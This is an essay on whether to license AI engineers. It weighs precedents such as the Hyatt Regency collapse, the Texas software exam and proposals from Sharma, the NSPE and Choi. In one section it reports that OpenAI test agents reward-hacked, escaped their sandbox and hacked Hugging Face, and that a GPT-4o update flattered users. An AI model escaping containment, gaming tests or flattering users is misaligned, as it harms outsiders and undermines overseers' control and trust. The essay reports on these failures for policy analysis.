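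NiSource also included regulator staff in more reviews, located and mapped the sensing lines at 2,072 regulator runs, and began installing automatic pressure controls on all its low-pressure systems. The replacement system in the Merrimack Valley has a regulator at every customer's meter, so one failure is very unlikely to affect many homes. If NiSource has fewer accidents from now on, it will be almost impossible to tell how much the seal helped. The automatic controls and household regulators probably matter more, since they can protect people even when an engineer repeats the mistake.

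### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, had walkways suspended from steel rods across its lobby. On July 17, 1981, during a crowded dance, the fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor walkway below it, and both crashed to the lobby floor. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200.

In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. Each walkway rested on a separate nut on the rod. This was awkward to build, because the nuts for the upper walkway had to sit partway along a very long rod. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other hanging the lower walkway from the upper one.

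The change doubled the load on the most important connection, although it looks harmless. In the original design, each nut under the upper walkway carried only its share of that walkway's weight, while the rod took the weight of the lower walkway directly. In the new design, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, so the same nut had to carry its share of both walkways' weight.

Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30 percent, which was barely enough to support the walkways without a crowd on them.

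Jack Gillum, a licensed engineer, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, also licensed, managed the project for Gillum's firm. The firm approved the fabricator's drawings with the new arrangement, but nobody calculated whether the connection was strong enough. The engineers said they had expected the fabricator to design the connection, while the fabricator thought the engineers already had. The firm also had a warning in 1979, when part of the lobby roof fell during construction, but it missed the fault when it checked the lobby's steelwork afterwards.

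In 1985 a Missouri administrative judge found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct. The state board revoked their licenses and their firm's authority to practice engineering, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Nobody faced criminal charges. Victims and their families received at least $140 million in settlements and judgments.

Licensing didn't prevent the collapse. Gillum and Duncan had met the state's education, experience and exam requirements, and the missing calculation was not difficult. An exam can test whether an engineer knows how to check a connection, but not whether he will remember to check it on a busy project when he thinks someone else already has. The NSPE's *After Tragedy Calls End License Exemption* concedes that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident, and that unlicensed engineers are not necessarily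 incompetent.

One collapse cannot show that licensing is useless either. Licensed engineers have sealed the plans for huge numbers of buildings that are still standing, and nobody knows how many would have fallen if anyone had been allowed to design them. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often similar buildings fail without licensed engineers, and American law leaves few such buildings to study.

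The case shows more clearly what a seal does after a failure. Both the engineers and the fabricator could plausibly say that the connection was the other's job. But an engineer who seals a structural design is responsible for it even if he delegates some of the work, and that settled the question. In the Merrimack Valley, by contrast, the NTSB couldn't determine exactly how three departments had together failed to plan for the sensing lines. The company was held responsible there, rather than an individual, and Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid a $53 million fine.

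Making a specific engineer responsible may make engineers more careful, which is the main benefit people hope for from requiring an engineer's seal on AI models. But Gillum and Duncan missed the fault even though they knew they could lose their licenses. The punishment was also slow, as the judge's finding came more than four years after the collapse.

### Licenses, building codes and inspections

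Buildings in the United States are generally safe, but a PE's license is only one of several protections. A building code sets the loads that a structure must carry. City officials review the plans before they issue a permit, and inspectors visit the site during construction. Insurers and lenders may also require their own checks. Many cities adopted building codes in the same decades that states began licensing engineers, so either could explain a long-run fall in collapses.

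The benefit of a license also depends on how many errors other checks catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 building designs contain a deadly error, and that licensing would cut this to 50. If plan reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors and inspectors catch half of the rest, licensing would reduce the number of designs with uncaught errors from 10 to 5.

| | Errors in designs | Left after plan review | Left after inspection |
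|---|---|---|---|
| Without licensing | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| With licensing | 50 | 10 | 5 |

In this example, licensing prevents 5 collapses, but it would prevent 50 if there were no plan review or inspection. A study of a well-inspected city could therefore find that licensing had a tiny effect, even though it halved the number of dangerous designs.

The table assumes that the checks work independently, and at the Hyatt they did not. Each party assumed the other had designed the connection. Similarly, a city reviewer who sees a PE's seal may look less carefully. If licensing made plan reviewers in the example catch 60 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, 10 errors would remain after inspection, the same number as without licensing.

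Frontier AI has far fewer outside checks than a hotel does, so a license could in principle prevent more failures in AI. But a structural engineer who seals a drawing vouches that it meets a code that other people wrote, which gives the required loads and safety margins as numbers. The Hyatt investigators could say that the connection had 30 percent of the required strength because the code specified that strength. No comparable code exists for frontier models, so an engineer asked to seal a model would have to decide for herself how safe it had to be.

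## Attempts to license software engineers and proposals for AI engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers by opening its professional engineer (PE) license to them. This is the closest precedent for licensing AI engineers, and it attracted very little interest.

At first, applicants could qualify through experience alone. The Texas board ended that route in 2006. No software exam existed, so candidates then had to pass one in another branch of engineering, which might have required a developer of banking systems to study circuit theory.

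NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) describes how the Texas board, NSPE and two branches of IEEE, an international association of electrical and computer engineers, tried to fix this by developing a national software engineering exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) offered it once a year from 2013.

In the first five sittings, 81 people took the software engineering exam. That total leaves out the last two sittings, but only 19 people had registered for the first of them. The April 2017 sitting drew 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to drop the software engineering exam after April 2019. Warden (2026), in *Why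 the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, estimates that the United States has about two million software engineers. By that estimate, roughly one in 25,000 took the exam.

### Why so few engineers took the exam

Passing the exam gave software engineers very little they didn't already have, because in effect no task was reserved for license holders. A firm that designs bridges needs a licensed engineer because the state will not accept plans without a seal. A software company can usually release a product whenever it likes, and no official asks who approved it. An NCEES official told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the boards aren't regulating the profession, and that few people with software degrees were taking even the first of the two PE exams.

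The industrial exemption removed most of the remaining pressure on software engineers to get licensed. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) lists wide exemptions in Texas, limited enforcement and a lack of interest in other states among the likely reasons software engineer licensing failed.

The profession's leaders were also divided. While IEEE's branches helped write the exam, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers. Hadley reports that the ACM called licensing "premature" and thought it unlikely to make software better or more reliable.

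Canada has relied more on restricting the job title. Its provinces generally reserve "engineer" for license holders, but Alberta changed its engineering law in 2023 to let software workers call themselves software engineers without a license. Restricting a title works more like certification than licensing, since people without a license can do the same work under another title, such as programmer.

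The low turnout in the United States is weak evidence about a compulsory license. Few people would take the bar exam if they could practice law without it. But the turnout does suggest that a license for AI engineers would attract few applicants if it came with the usual exemption for employees and reserved no tasks for license holders.

Some of the obstacles to licensing software engineers are smaller in frontier AI. Warden, a software engineer who has worked at Apple, thinks restricting who may write software is hopeless because many programmers are self-taught and can work from anywhere in the world. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a self-taught programmer could afford. The workforce is also smaller. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, cites a 2019 estimate ranging from 22,000 highly trained AI specialists to 300,000 researchers and practitioners worldwide,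 and notes that a small occupation is easier to define. These numbers have surely grown, but only a fraction of these people work at frontier companies.

The politics could also change quickly. Warden writes that California began requiring civil engineers to have a license after the St. Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. He expects outsiders to impose rules on software too if engineers don't propose their own.

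### Sharma's federal board

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has produced the most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers. She argued for a license in the Lawfare essay *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and worked out more of the institutions in her article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). In Britain, a writer in the Law Gazette has made a similar argument under the slogan "a code for coders".

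Sharma wants Congress to create a national licensing board. Most professions have state boards, but she thinks AI crosses borders too easily for that. In 2023, she left open whether federal or state law should require the license, and described a board of AI engineers. In the 2025 version, she added members of the public and suggested equal numbers of practicing and non-practicing AI engineers. In an interview published by Fordham, she also suggested barring board members from practicing while they serve, or giving half the seats to people from related or affected fields.

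This is a serious answer to the problem of boards run by the people they regulate, and engineers from one frontier company would be less likely to judge a competitor's staff. But the board would know less about current work, because an engineer who left a frontier company two years ago may never have used the methods that a complaint is about.

The board would first have to define AI engineering. Sharma says it "must include training models", but leaves the board to decide whether it also includes collecting the training data or testing the finished model. The board could later create several grades of license, or let unlicensed engineers do some tasks once reserved for licensed ones, as nurse practitioners now do some of the work once reserved for doctors.

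A flexible definition suits a field that changes every few months. But a board that defines its own authority can expand it, and engineers need to know in advance which work is illegal without a license. Congress could limit both problems by listing in the law a few tasks reserved for licensed engineers and requiring the board to give public notice before adding any.

To qualify, engineers would have to complete some standardized training and prove their competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to require courses in safety, security or ethics, which few now do. She doesn't insist on an exam. The 2023 essay would let the board choose among an exam, a degree and years of work experience, so it is still an open question whether an exam could test the right knowledge.

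License holders would then have to follow technical and ethical standards written for particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years developing it by reviewing research, drafting and testing criteria, and inviting public criticism. She considers the existing AI standards, from the ACM and the federal government's standards institute, sparse by comparison.

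The comparison shows how hard the job would be. A six-year process that began when ChatGPT appeared in the fall of 2022 would still have about two years to run. Some critics think the field is too young for standards. Sharma replies that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. That seems right, but the refining could be slow. A board could quickly forbid engineers to falsify a safety test, for example, but it would take much longer to agree on which tests are good enough.

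Sharma also departs from the usual model on enforcement. State medical boards are short of money and staff, and the public often thinks they are too lenient with doctors. She therefore wants a well-funded board, open disciplinary proceedings, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards. She cites accounting as a precedent, where the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces standards. She hopes the threat of losing a license would help engineers refuse dangerous orders.

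FTC enforcement is in some tension with Sharma's main argument. She prefers a self-governing profession to ordinary regulation because she thinks government lacks the expertise and speed to keep up with AI. An FTC lawyer trying to decide whether an engineer tested a model properly would have the same problem, and would probably have to ask other AI engineers. The arrangement could still be an improvement, because engineers would supply the expert evidence, as doctors do in malpractice trials, but would no longer decide whether to bring a case against a colleague.

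Sharma doesn't expect any of this to happen soon. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, an October interview for Fordham's news site, Gosier (2026) asked her how to bring it about, and she said it was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". She thinks engineers first need ways to meet, share information and learn from each other across companies, because professions develop that way. In the other Fordham interview, she predicted that engineers would come to support licensing, as doctors did. She said doctors lobbied against licenses until they faced a flood of lawsuits, and then lobbied for them.

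### Would the license cover frontier models?

Sharma argues that licenses have traditionally applied to people who offer the public an expert service, so she would exempt engineers "in research labs or diffuse open-source communities." In her view, they are not building systems for the public, just as a physician studying new treatments in a laboratory is not practicing medicine. She accepts that research may need some other kind of regulation.

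She also uses the exemption to answer people who fear that licensing would slow innovation. She told Fordham that she thinks of innovation as discovery rather than commercialization, and doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market as long as research stays free.

The exemption makes sense for a graduate student with a small model. A frontier AI company is harder to classify, because people often call these companies "labs" and many of their staff are researchers. Suppose a research team spends four months training a model, and a product team then spends two months preparing it for customers. If "research lab" describes where people work, the first team would need no license, even though it made most of the decisions that gave the model its abilities.

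That reading would contradict Sharma's statement that AI engineering must include training models. A more natural reading is that the exemption depends on what the model is for. Her article proposes licenses to build "commercial AI products", and a team training a model for its company to sell is building one from the first day.

But companies don't always know what a model will be used for when they train it. They may train one as an experiment, find that it works unusually well, and decide to sell it. A board could require a licensed engineer to review the whole project before release, but by then the training would be finished, and the engineer would be checking decisions other people had already made.

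Internal use creates a larger gap. If a company trained a model only to write in-house software or run in-house experiments, the exemption would seem to apply on either reading, because no customer would use the model. But the model could harm outsiders. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally in July 2026 got onto the open internet and hacked at least two other companies. It is unclear whether Sharma's exemption would have covered the engineers who ran that test, since that may depend on what OpenAI planned to do with the models.

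Sharma wrote her article mainly about harmful products. She had raised the possibility of "rogue AI" in the long term, but told Gosier that she "did not really expect it to be this soon". Her medical comparison works less well for rogue AI, because a model with an internet connection can hurt people outside the building, unlike a new drug in a laboratory dish.

Sharma presumably means the exemption for open-source work to cover scattered volunteers, not companies that give their models away. Elsewhere in the article, she imagines the profession deciding that nobody should release highly capable models as open source. Meta could not then force its employees to release one, because they would be committing malpractice. This example works only if those employees have licenses. But exempting volunteers is still a problem, because if they modify a powerful model and post it online, as many people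 may use it as if a company had sold it.

Legislators could narrow these gaps by basing the license on the scale of the work. They might require one for anyone who approves a training run above a set amount of computing power, or who connects a model of that size to the internet, whatever the company plans to do with it. Nearly all students and volunteers could still work without a license. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a volunteer who modifies an existing model may need very little of it.

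### Licensing by danger to the public

The NSPE bases its position on a system's danger rather than its commercial purpose. It currently says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as professional engineers. Its list of critical fields includes energy, water, healthcare and transportation. It also wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first launch, which is sensible because AI models change so often.

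This would cover some work that Sharma's exemption might leave out. For example, an electricity company that builds an AI system for its own control room doesn't sell the system to the public, but the system clearly affects public safety.

If "direct" is read strictly, the NSPE's position could require licenses from thousands of people who use frontier models but from none of the people who make them. Suppose a water company adapts a frontier model to control how much chlorine goes into the supply. The company's engineers have a direct effect on safety, but the engineers who trained the model may never have heard of the company. Similarly, if a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the terrorist's own actions come between the model's engineers and the victims.

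The NSPE also doesn't explain in its position statement how licensing would work. If it means that AI engineers should get an ordinary PE license, they would face the same problem Texans had before 2013, because the software exam is no longer offered. Someone would have to write a new exam, or AI engineers would have to qualify in another branch of engineering. Unless states also repealed the industrial exemption, many employees of AI companies might not need the license at all.

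Mittelstadt, whose work Hadley reviews, also suggests starting with engineers whose tools carry unusual risks or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that the law licenses people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to replace them. For example, a radiologic technician usually needs a license, but somebody who builds software to do the technician's job does not.

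Warden proposes voluntary professional accreditation, possibly from the ACM, instead of a compulsory license. He hopes employers would come to value it for senior jobs. He would also give every software project a single named owner who could veto decisions that affect safety. This would include the most useful feature of an engineer's seal, personal responsibility, without controlling who may enter the occupation. But the veto would be a professional norm, not a law, and Warden admits that executives could still dismiss an owner who used it.

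| Proposal | Who needs a license | For which tasks | Who decides | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Training models, and other tasks that the board adds | A federal board with public members, and an agency such as the FTC for enforcement | Research labs and open-source communities |
| NSPE | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee certain AI systems | Work on systems with a direct impact on public safety | Not specified | Systems without a direct impact on public safety |
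| Warden | Nobody, because accreditation is voluntary | None | A professional body, possibly the ACM | Not applicable |

### Choi's doubts about a professional standard

Sharma also wants courts to judge AI engineers as they judge doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, the jury can decide only whether the defendant followed the profession's customary practices, as expert witnesses describe them. A doctor who follows a respectable minority view is safe from liability. A review of Choi's work in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that ordinary negligence could expose AI engineers to far more liability than malpractice would.

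Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks the professional standard suits an occupation if its work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, serious harm sometimes happens even when practitioners are competent, and society needs the service despite the harm. He had argued in 2020 that software engineers meet all three conditions. He thinks it is less clear whether AI engineers, whom he calls AI modelers, meet them.

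One of his reasons is that they exercise less judgment. He says they mostly use ready-made software, choose settings that have worked before, and let the training process build the model. A model's error rate is also easier to measure than the faults in ordinary software. Experts might therefore agree on basic standards, and juries could then apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. Choi concedes that many choices still rest on trial and error. His description also seems to fit a small team retraining an existing model better than a frontier company building a new one.

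Choi's larger doubt is about how much people need AI. In 2024, he thought they could still manage without it much more easily than without doctors, lawyers or ordinary software. He compared AI to early aviation. An influential 1938 summary of American injury law classed flying as "ultrahazardous", which meant that aircraft operators had to pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. Choi favored this rule, called strict liability, for AI for the time being. He expected courts to move away from it as AI became part of ordinary life, so his conclusion depends on how much people now rely on AI.

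Sharma says that Choi is skeptical because the field is young and lacks agreed standards, and replies that these are good reasons to create a profession. This description of Choi's view is only partly accurate. In Choi's theory, disagreement among experts is a reason to use the professional standard, because a jury can't be expected to settle it, and the standard would be unnecessary if the experts agreed.

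Sharma and Choi disagree more clearly about whether AI engineers need a license to be protected by the professional standard. Sharma believes that courts will refuse to apply the standard to them unless the law requires them to have licenses. Choi says that a license is neither necessary nor sufficient. Courts began treating doctors and lawyers as professionals when their education and ethics were still unsettled, and many occupations with similar credentials have never received the same treatment.

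Congress could license engineers and still make companies strictly liable for harm. But Choi raises an objection to any self-governing profession of AI engineers. Many leaders of the field have publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival, and he asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its most prominent members think self-government can't work. The public members and outside enforcement that Sharma proposes would partly answer this objection, although AI engineers would still write most of the standards.

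### When AI writes the code

In October 2026, Jonathan Bellack published a series on licensing software engineers in Platformocracy, his newsletter about technology and politics. *Explainer #10* (Bellack, 2026) retells a story from Ken Schwaber, who helped create a popular method of organizing software projects. A cook famous for his burgers has run out of beef, and a traveler is waiting. There is a freshly dead squirrel by the back door, and the traveler can't see into the kitchen. Schwaber wanted engineers to behave like a cook who would never serve the squirrel, since only they know whether their software is sound. Bellack adds that without licenses, software engineers don't get the trust people give architects and have to rely on their own professionalism.

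The story is a version of Akerlof's used-car problem, but the cook in it owns the restaurant, while an engineer at a frontier AI company is an employee. If the company decides to release an unsafe product, an honest engineer can help only by refusing to work on it or by telling somebody.

Bellack (2026) argues in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* that companies may stop hiring beginner software engineers because AI now does much of the work they have traditionally learned from, such as fixing small faults and adding minor features. Without beginners who move on to whole systems, there would eventually be no experienced engineers. Architects solved a similar problem long ago. Young architects start with analysis and drawings rather than small buildings, and gradually take on more as licensed architects review their work. Getting the license requires a degree, a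 six-part exam and often years of recorded experience, and usually takes more than a decade from the start of college.

Bellack expects software engineers to train in much the same way, with AI agents in place of the builders. He also thinks the risks are growing, because a beginner directing many agents can do far more damage than one who writes code by hand.

This is a plausible reason for employers to want a new kind of qualification, but a weaker reason for the law to require one, since a voluntary certificate could cover the same training. Architecture's timetable also looks too slow for AI. Someone who started college in 2016 and took ten years to qualify would have begun before researchers invented the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

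AI agents also make it harder to define the reserved tasks. If only license holders may train a frontier model, and agents do most of the work, the license has to apply to the person who directs and checks the agents. The PE license already works roughly like this, but a PE can question an assistant about a drawing and understand the answer. One engineer may not be able to supervise hundreds of agents closely enough for her approval to mean much.

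### Voluntary certificates

Individuals can already get certificates in ethical AI, but there is little sign that these change how they work. Hadley reported in 2022 that programs from CertNexus, a certification company, and Udemy, which sells online courses, were short and appeared to have few takers. She cites no study of whether people who complete them build safer systems. The closest evidence she gives is an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave students and software professionals 11 ethical decisions of the kind that arise in software work. Reading the ACM's code of ethics first made no difference to their answers. A certificate course takes longer than reading a code and might do more, but the code had no effect even on hypothetical decisions, with no manager pressing for a release.

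## Would an examination test what frontier AI safety requires?

A compulsory exam would have more force than a voluntary certificate, but for it to make frontier AI safer, four things have to be true:

1. Serious failures happen because individual engineers lack knowledge.
2. Experts agree on that knowledge well enough to examine people on it.
3. The exam would keep out people who lack the knowledge, or make them learn it.
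4. People, rather than AI systems, do the work in which the knowledge matters.

Doubts about these premises compound. Suppose ignorance causes 30 percent of serious failures, an exam can cover half of the missing knowledge, the exam closes half of that gap among the people who do the work, and people still do half of the work. The exam would then prevent 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of serious failures, or slightly under 4 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but recent incidents and research give some idea of each.

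### What went wrong in recent failures

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a routine test of their hacking ability got out of their "sandbox", an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on how they did it.

The report describes several causes. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards, accepting a known risk so that the test would show what the models could really do. The guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. OpenAI also had warnings. In May, agents had used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they had caused an outage in it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

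Other causes had no known remedy. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They were trying to solve the test in a way its designers hadn't intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing, and no company can reliably prevent it. Testing engineers on the definition of reward hacking would not have kept the agents in the sandbox.

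An earlier, less dramatic failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery.

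Many failures are ordinary programming mistakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, built on the company's model Claude, that reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. It calls the engineers who wrote that code "among the best in the world" at building such systems. Anthropic has reasons to praise both its engineers and its product, but the engineers probably made these mistakes despite knowing how to avoid them.

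| Failure | Main causes | What an exam might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Missed warnings, safeguards switched off on purpose, an unknown flaw, no cure for reward hacking | Staff might have recognized the warnings |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts overridden, no test for flattery | Probably little |
| Bugs on Anthropic's chat website | Slips by skilled engineers | Probably little |

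Three cases are too few to estimate what share of failures comes from ignorance, and the companies wrote the accounts themselves. A company would rather blame a hard problem than admit that it hired people who didn't understand their jobs. Lack of knowledge also partly explains the missed warnings. An engineer who had studied how accidents develop in other industries might have taken the agents' behavior in May more seriously. That knowledge can be taught, and it is probably the best exam topic these incidents suggest.

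### Is the knowledge settled enough?

People who oppose standards for AI engineers often say that AI engineering is an art, with no agreed right answers. Sharma replies that people say the same about medicine and law. During an operation, a surgeon may discover something that ruins the plan, and no guideline can cover every such surprise, but the profession still has clear rules it can enforce.

A profession can set standards before it has certainty, but medical exams mostly avoid the uncertain parts of medicine. They can cover anatomy, drug doses and sterile technique, which doctors have settled by seeing what happened to very large numbers of patients. AI engineers have some equivalents, such as statistics and computer security, but no agreed way to tell whether a powerful new model is safe.

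Regulators can require "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but Sharma doubts that they can specify what separates good red-teaming from a perfunctory exercise, because the answer keeps changing. Engineers writing an exam would have the same trouble, since their answer would still have to be correct when candidates took it.

Even experts with access to private data can interpret it differently. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, checked part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An examiner could not fairly fail a candidate for taking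 either side of that disagreement.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured more systematically whether safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

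Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgments that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and these were less than a fifth of the total.

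Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that another researcher would make the same choice 77 percent of the time. For each proposal, they drew a random score from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first one, then checked which proposal scored higher. They drew the scores separately because often no single such researcher had scored both proposals. In the 50 pairs where they could use one researcher's scores for both, agreement was 83 percent.

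Suppose a board made a 50-question exam from such pairs, with one expert's choices as the answer key and a pass mark of 70 percent. A second expert who matches the key 77 percent of the time would have a 9 percent chance of failing. If the board used typical pairs instead of clear ones, the second expert would match the key only 53 percent of the time and would have about a 1 percent chance of passing. An exam in this kind of judgment is therefore possible only if examiners leave out most of the questions on which experts differ, which engineers can't do at work.

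Ranking research proposals is harder than knowing the basics, and ten researchers, who sometimes judged proposals outside their specialties, may not represent the field. The result probably exaggerates how much safety researchers disagree in general. The reasons for their disagreements are more revealing. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
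|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Ignorance of earlier work caused 9 percent of the disagreements, and it is the cause that a course of study could most obviously correct. Different expectations and priorities caused 44 percent, and an exam on those could only reward candidates for agreeing with the examiners.

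### How fast would a syllabus age?

Anthropic says the length of software tasks that AI models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, up from a rate of every seven months earlier. In March 2024, its best model could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer model could do tasks that take a person 12 hours.

Someone writing an exam syllabus in March 2024 would sensibly have focused on chatbots that give harmful answers. A candidate who passed that exam in 2026 would have learned little about supervising agents that work alone for hours and message each other, which OpenAI's staff needed to understand that summer. A professional engineer's license takes about eight years to earn, and a new exam also takes time to write and approve.

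Some of the syllabus would last much longer. Engineers will still need to know statistics, restrict access to dangerous systems, and keep honest records of tests. But these are the subjects that engineers at frontier companies are most likely to have mastered already. They are more likely to lack the newest knowledge, which would expire soonest. A short compulsory course every year would address that gap better than an entrance exam, if somebody kept the course current.

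### Who would fail the exam?

An exam changes who gets hired only when it excludes someone the employer would otherwise have hired. If the employer already rejects nearly everyone who lacks the required knowledge, the exam will exclude few additional unqualified people, and the qualified candidates it wrongly fails will matter more relative to that benefit.

Suppose a frontier company and a smaller firm each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 lack some basic knowledge. The frontier company interviews rigorously and hires 100 of the 800 who have the knowledge and 2 of the 200 who lack it. The smaller firm hires 100 people more or less at random. The government then introduces an exam that fails 80 percent of the people who lack the knowledge and, by bad luck, 5 percent of those who have it.

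| | Frontier company | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hires who have the knowledge | 100 | 80 |
| Hires who lack it | 2 | 20 |
| Failures among those who lack it | 1.6 | 16 |
| Failures among those who have it | 5 | 4 |

At the frontier company, the exam excludes about three competent people for every one who lacks the knowledge, compared with one competent person for every four who lack it at the smaller firm. The exam is therefore much more useful where employers select badly. Competent people could retake it, which would reduce the harm at both companies, but people who lack the knowledge could retake it too.

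This example assumes that the frontier company's interviews cover the same knowledge as the exam, but they might not. A company that hires for research ability and speed might never ask applicants how they would test a model for dangerous behavior. Its new staff could then lack safety knowledge about as often as the applicants did, and the smaller firm's column would better describe both companies.

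It is uncertain how common that is, but an exam looks like an expensive way to fix it. People who can train a frontier model can usually learn a testing procedure in a few days, so the company could teach it to them. A law might still be useful to make the company do so. Most of the benefit would then come from the teaching, as it probably did for the midwives, and the teaching would help only if there were a procedure worth learning.

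Basic errors may be more common at smaller firms that adapt frontier models for their own products. Sharma wrote in 2023 that some people were building models without knowing enough elementary statistics to tell whether a model suited its purpose. She gave no figures, but the claim is plausible.

For example, a firm might adapt a model to look for a disease that one patient in 100 has. The model flags 90 percent of the patients who are ill and 9 percent of those who are healthy. It gives the right answer for 91 percent of patients, and an engineer might report that number to a hospital as a good result. But most of the patients it flags are healthy, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. Of 10,000 patients, it would flag 90 who were ill and 891 who were healthy, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be right.

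Any introductory statistics course covers this mistake, and an exam could test for it cheaply. An exam for these firms would meet the premises about knowledge and selection much better than one for frontier engineers. But it would mainly protect patients and other users and do little about rare large accidents.

### How much of the work do people still do?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code themselves.

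Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the quality of each line had stayed the same, the figure would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

AI also seems to be speeding up research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). A small METR team examined internal data for 11 weeks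 and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Researchers must have sped up more than progress has, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she calls her estimate very uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. These figures measure speed, not the share of research that AI does, but a tenfold speed-up would be hard to explain if people were still doing most of the work by hand.

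AI agents have begun to do safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude agents ten measurable problems, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, and had them look for ways to retrain small models to reduce these problems. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

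The agents had an advantage because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150, so it must have been partly due to luck. The problems all had benchmarks that a computer could score, which many safety questions do not. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

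### What would a reviewer's license certify?

If AI writes most of the code, a licensed engineer mainly certifies that she has reviewed it, and there can be a lot to review. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems under the supervision of one engineer, who estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reviewing each fix for just 15 minutes would take more than 200 hours, or five working weeks. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck.

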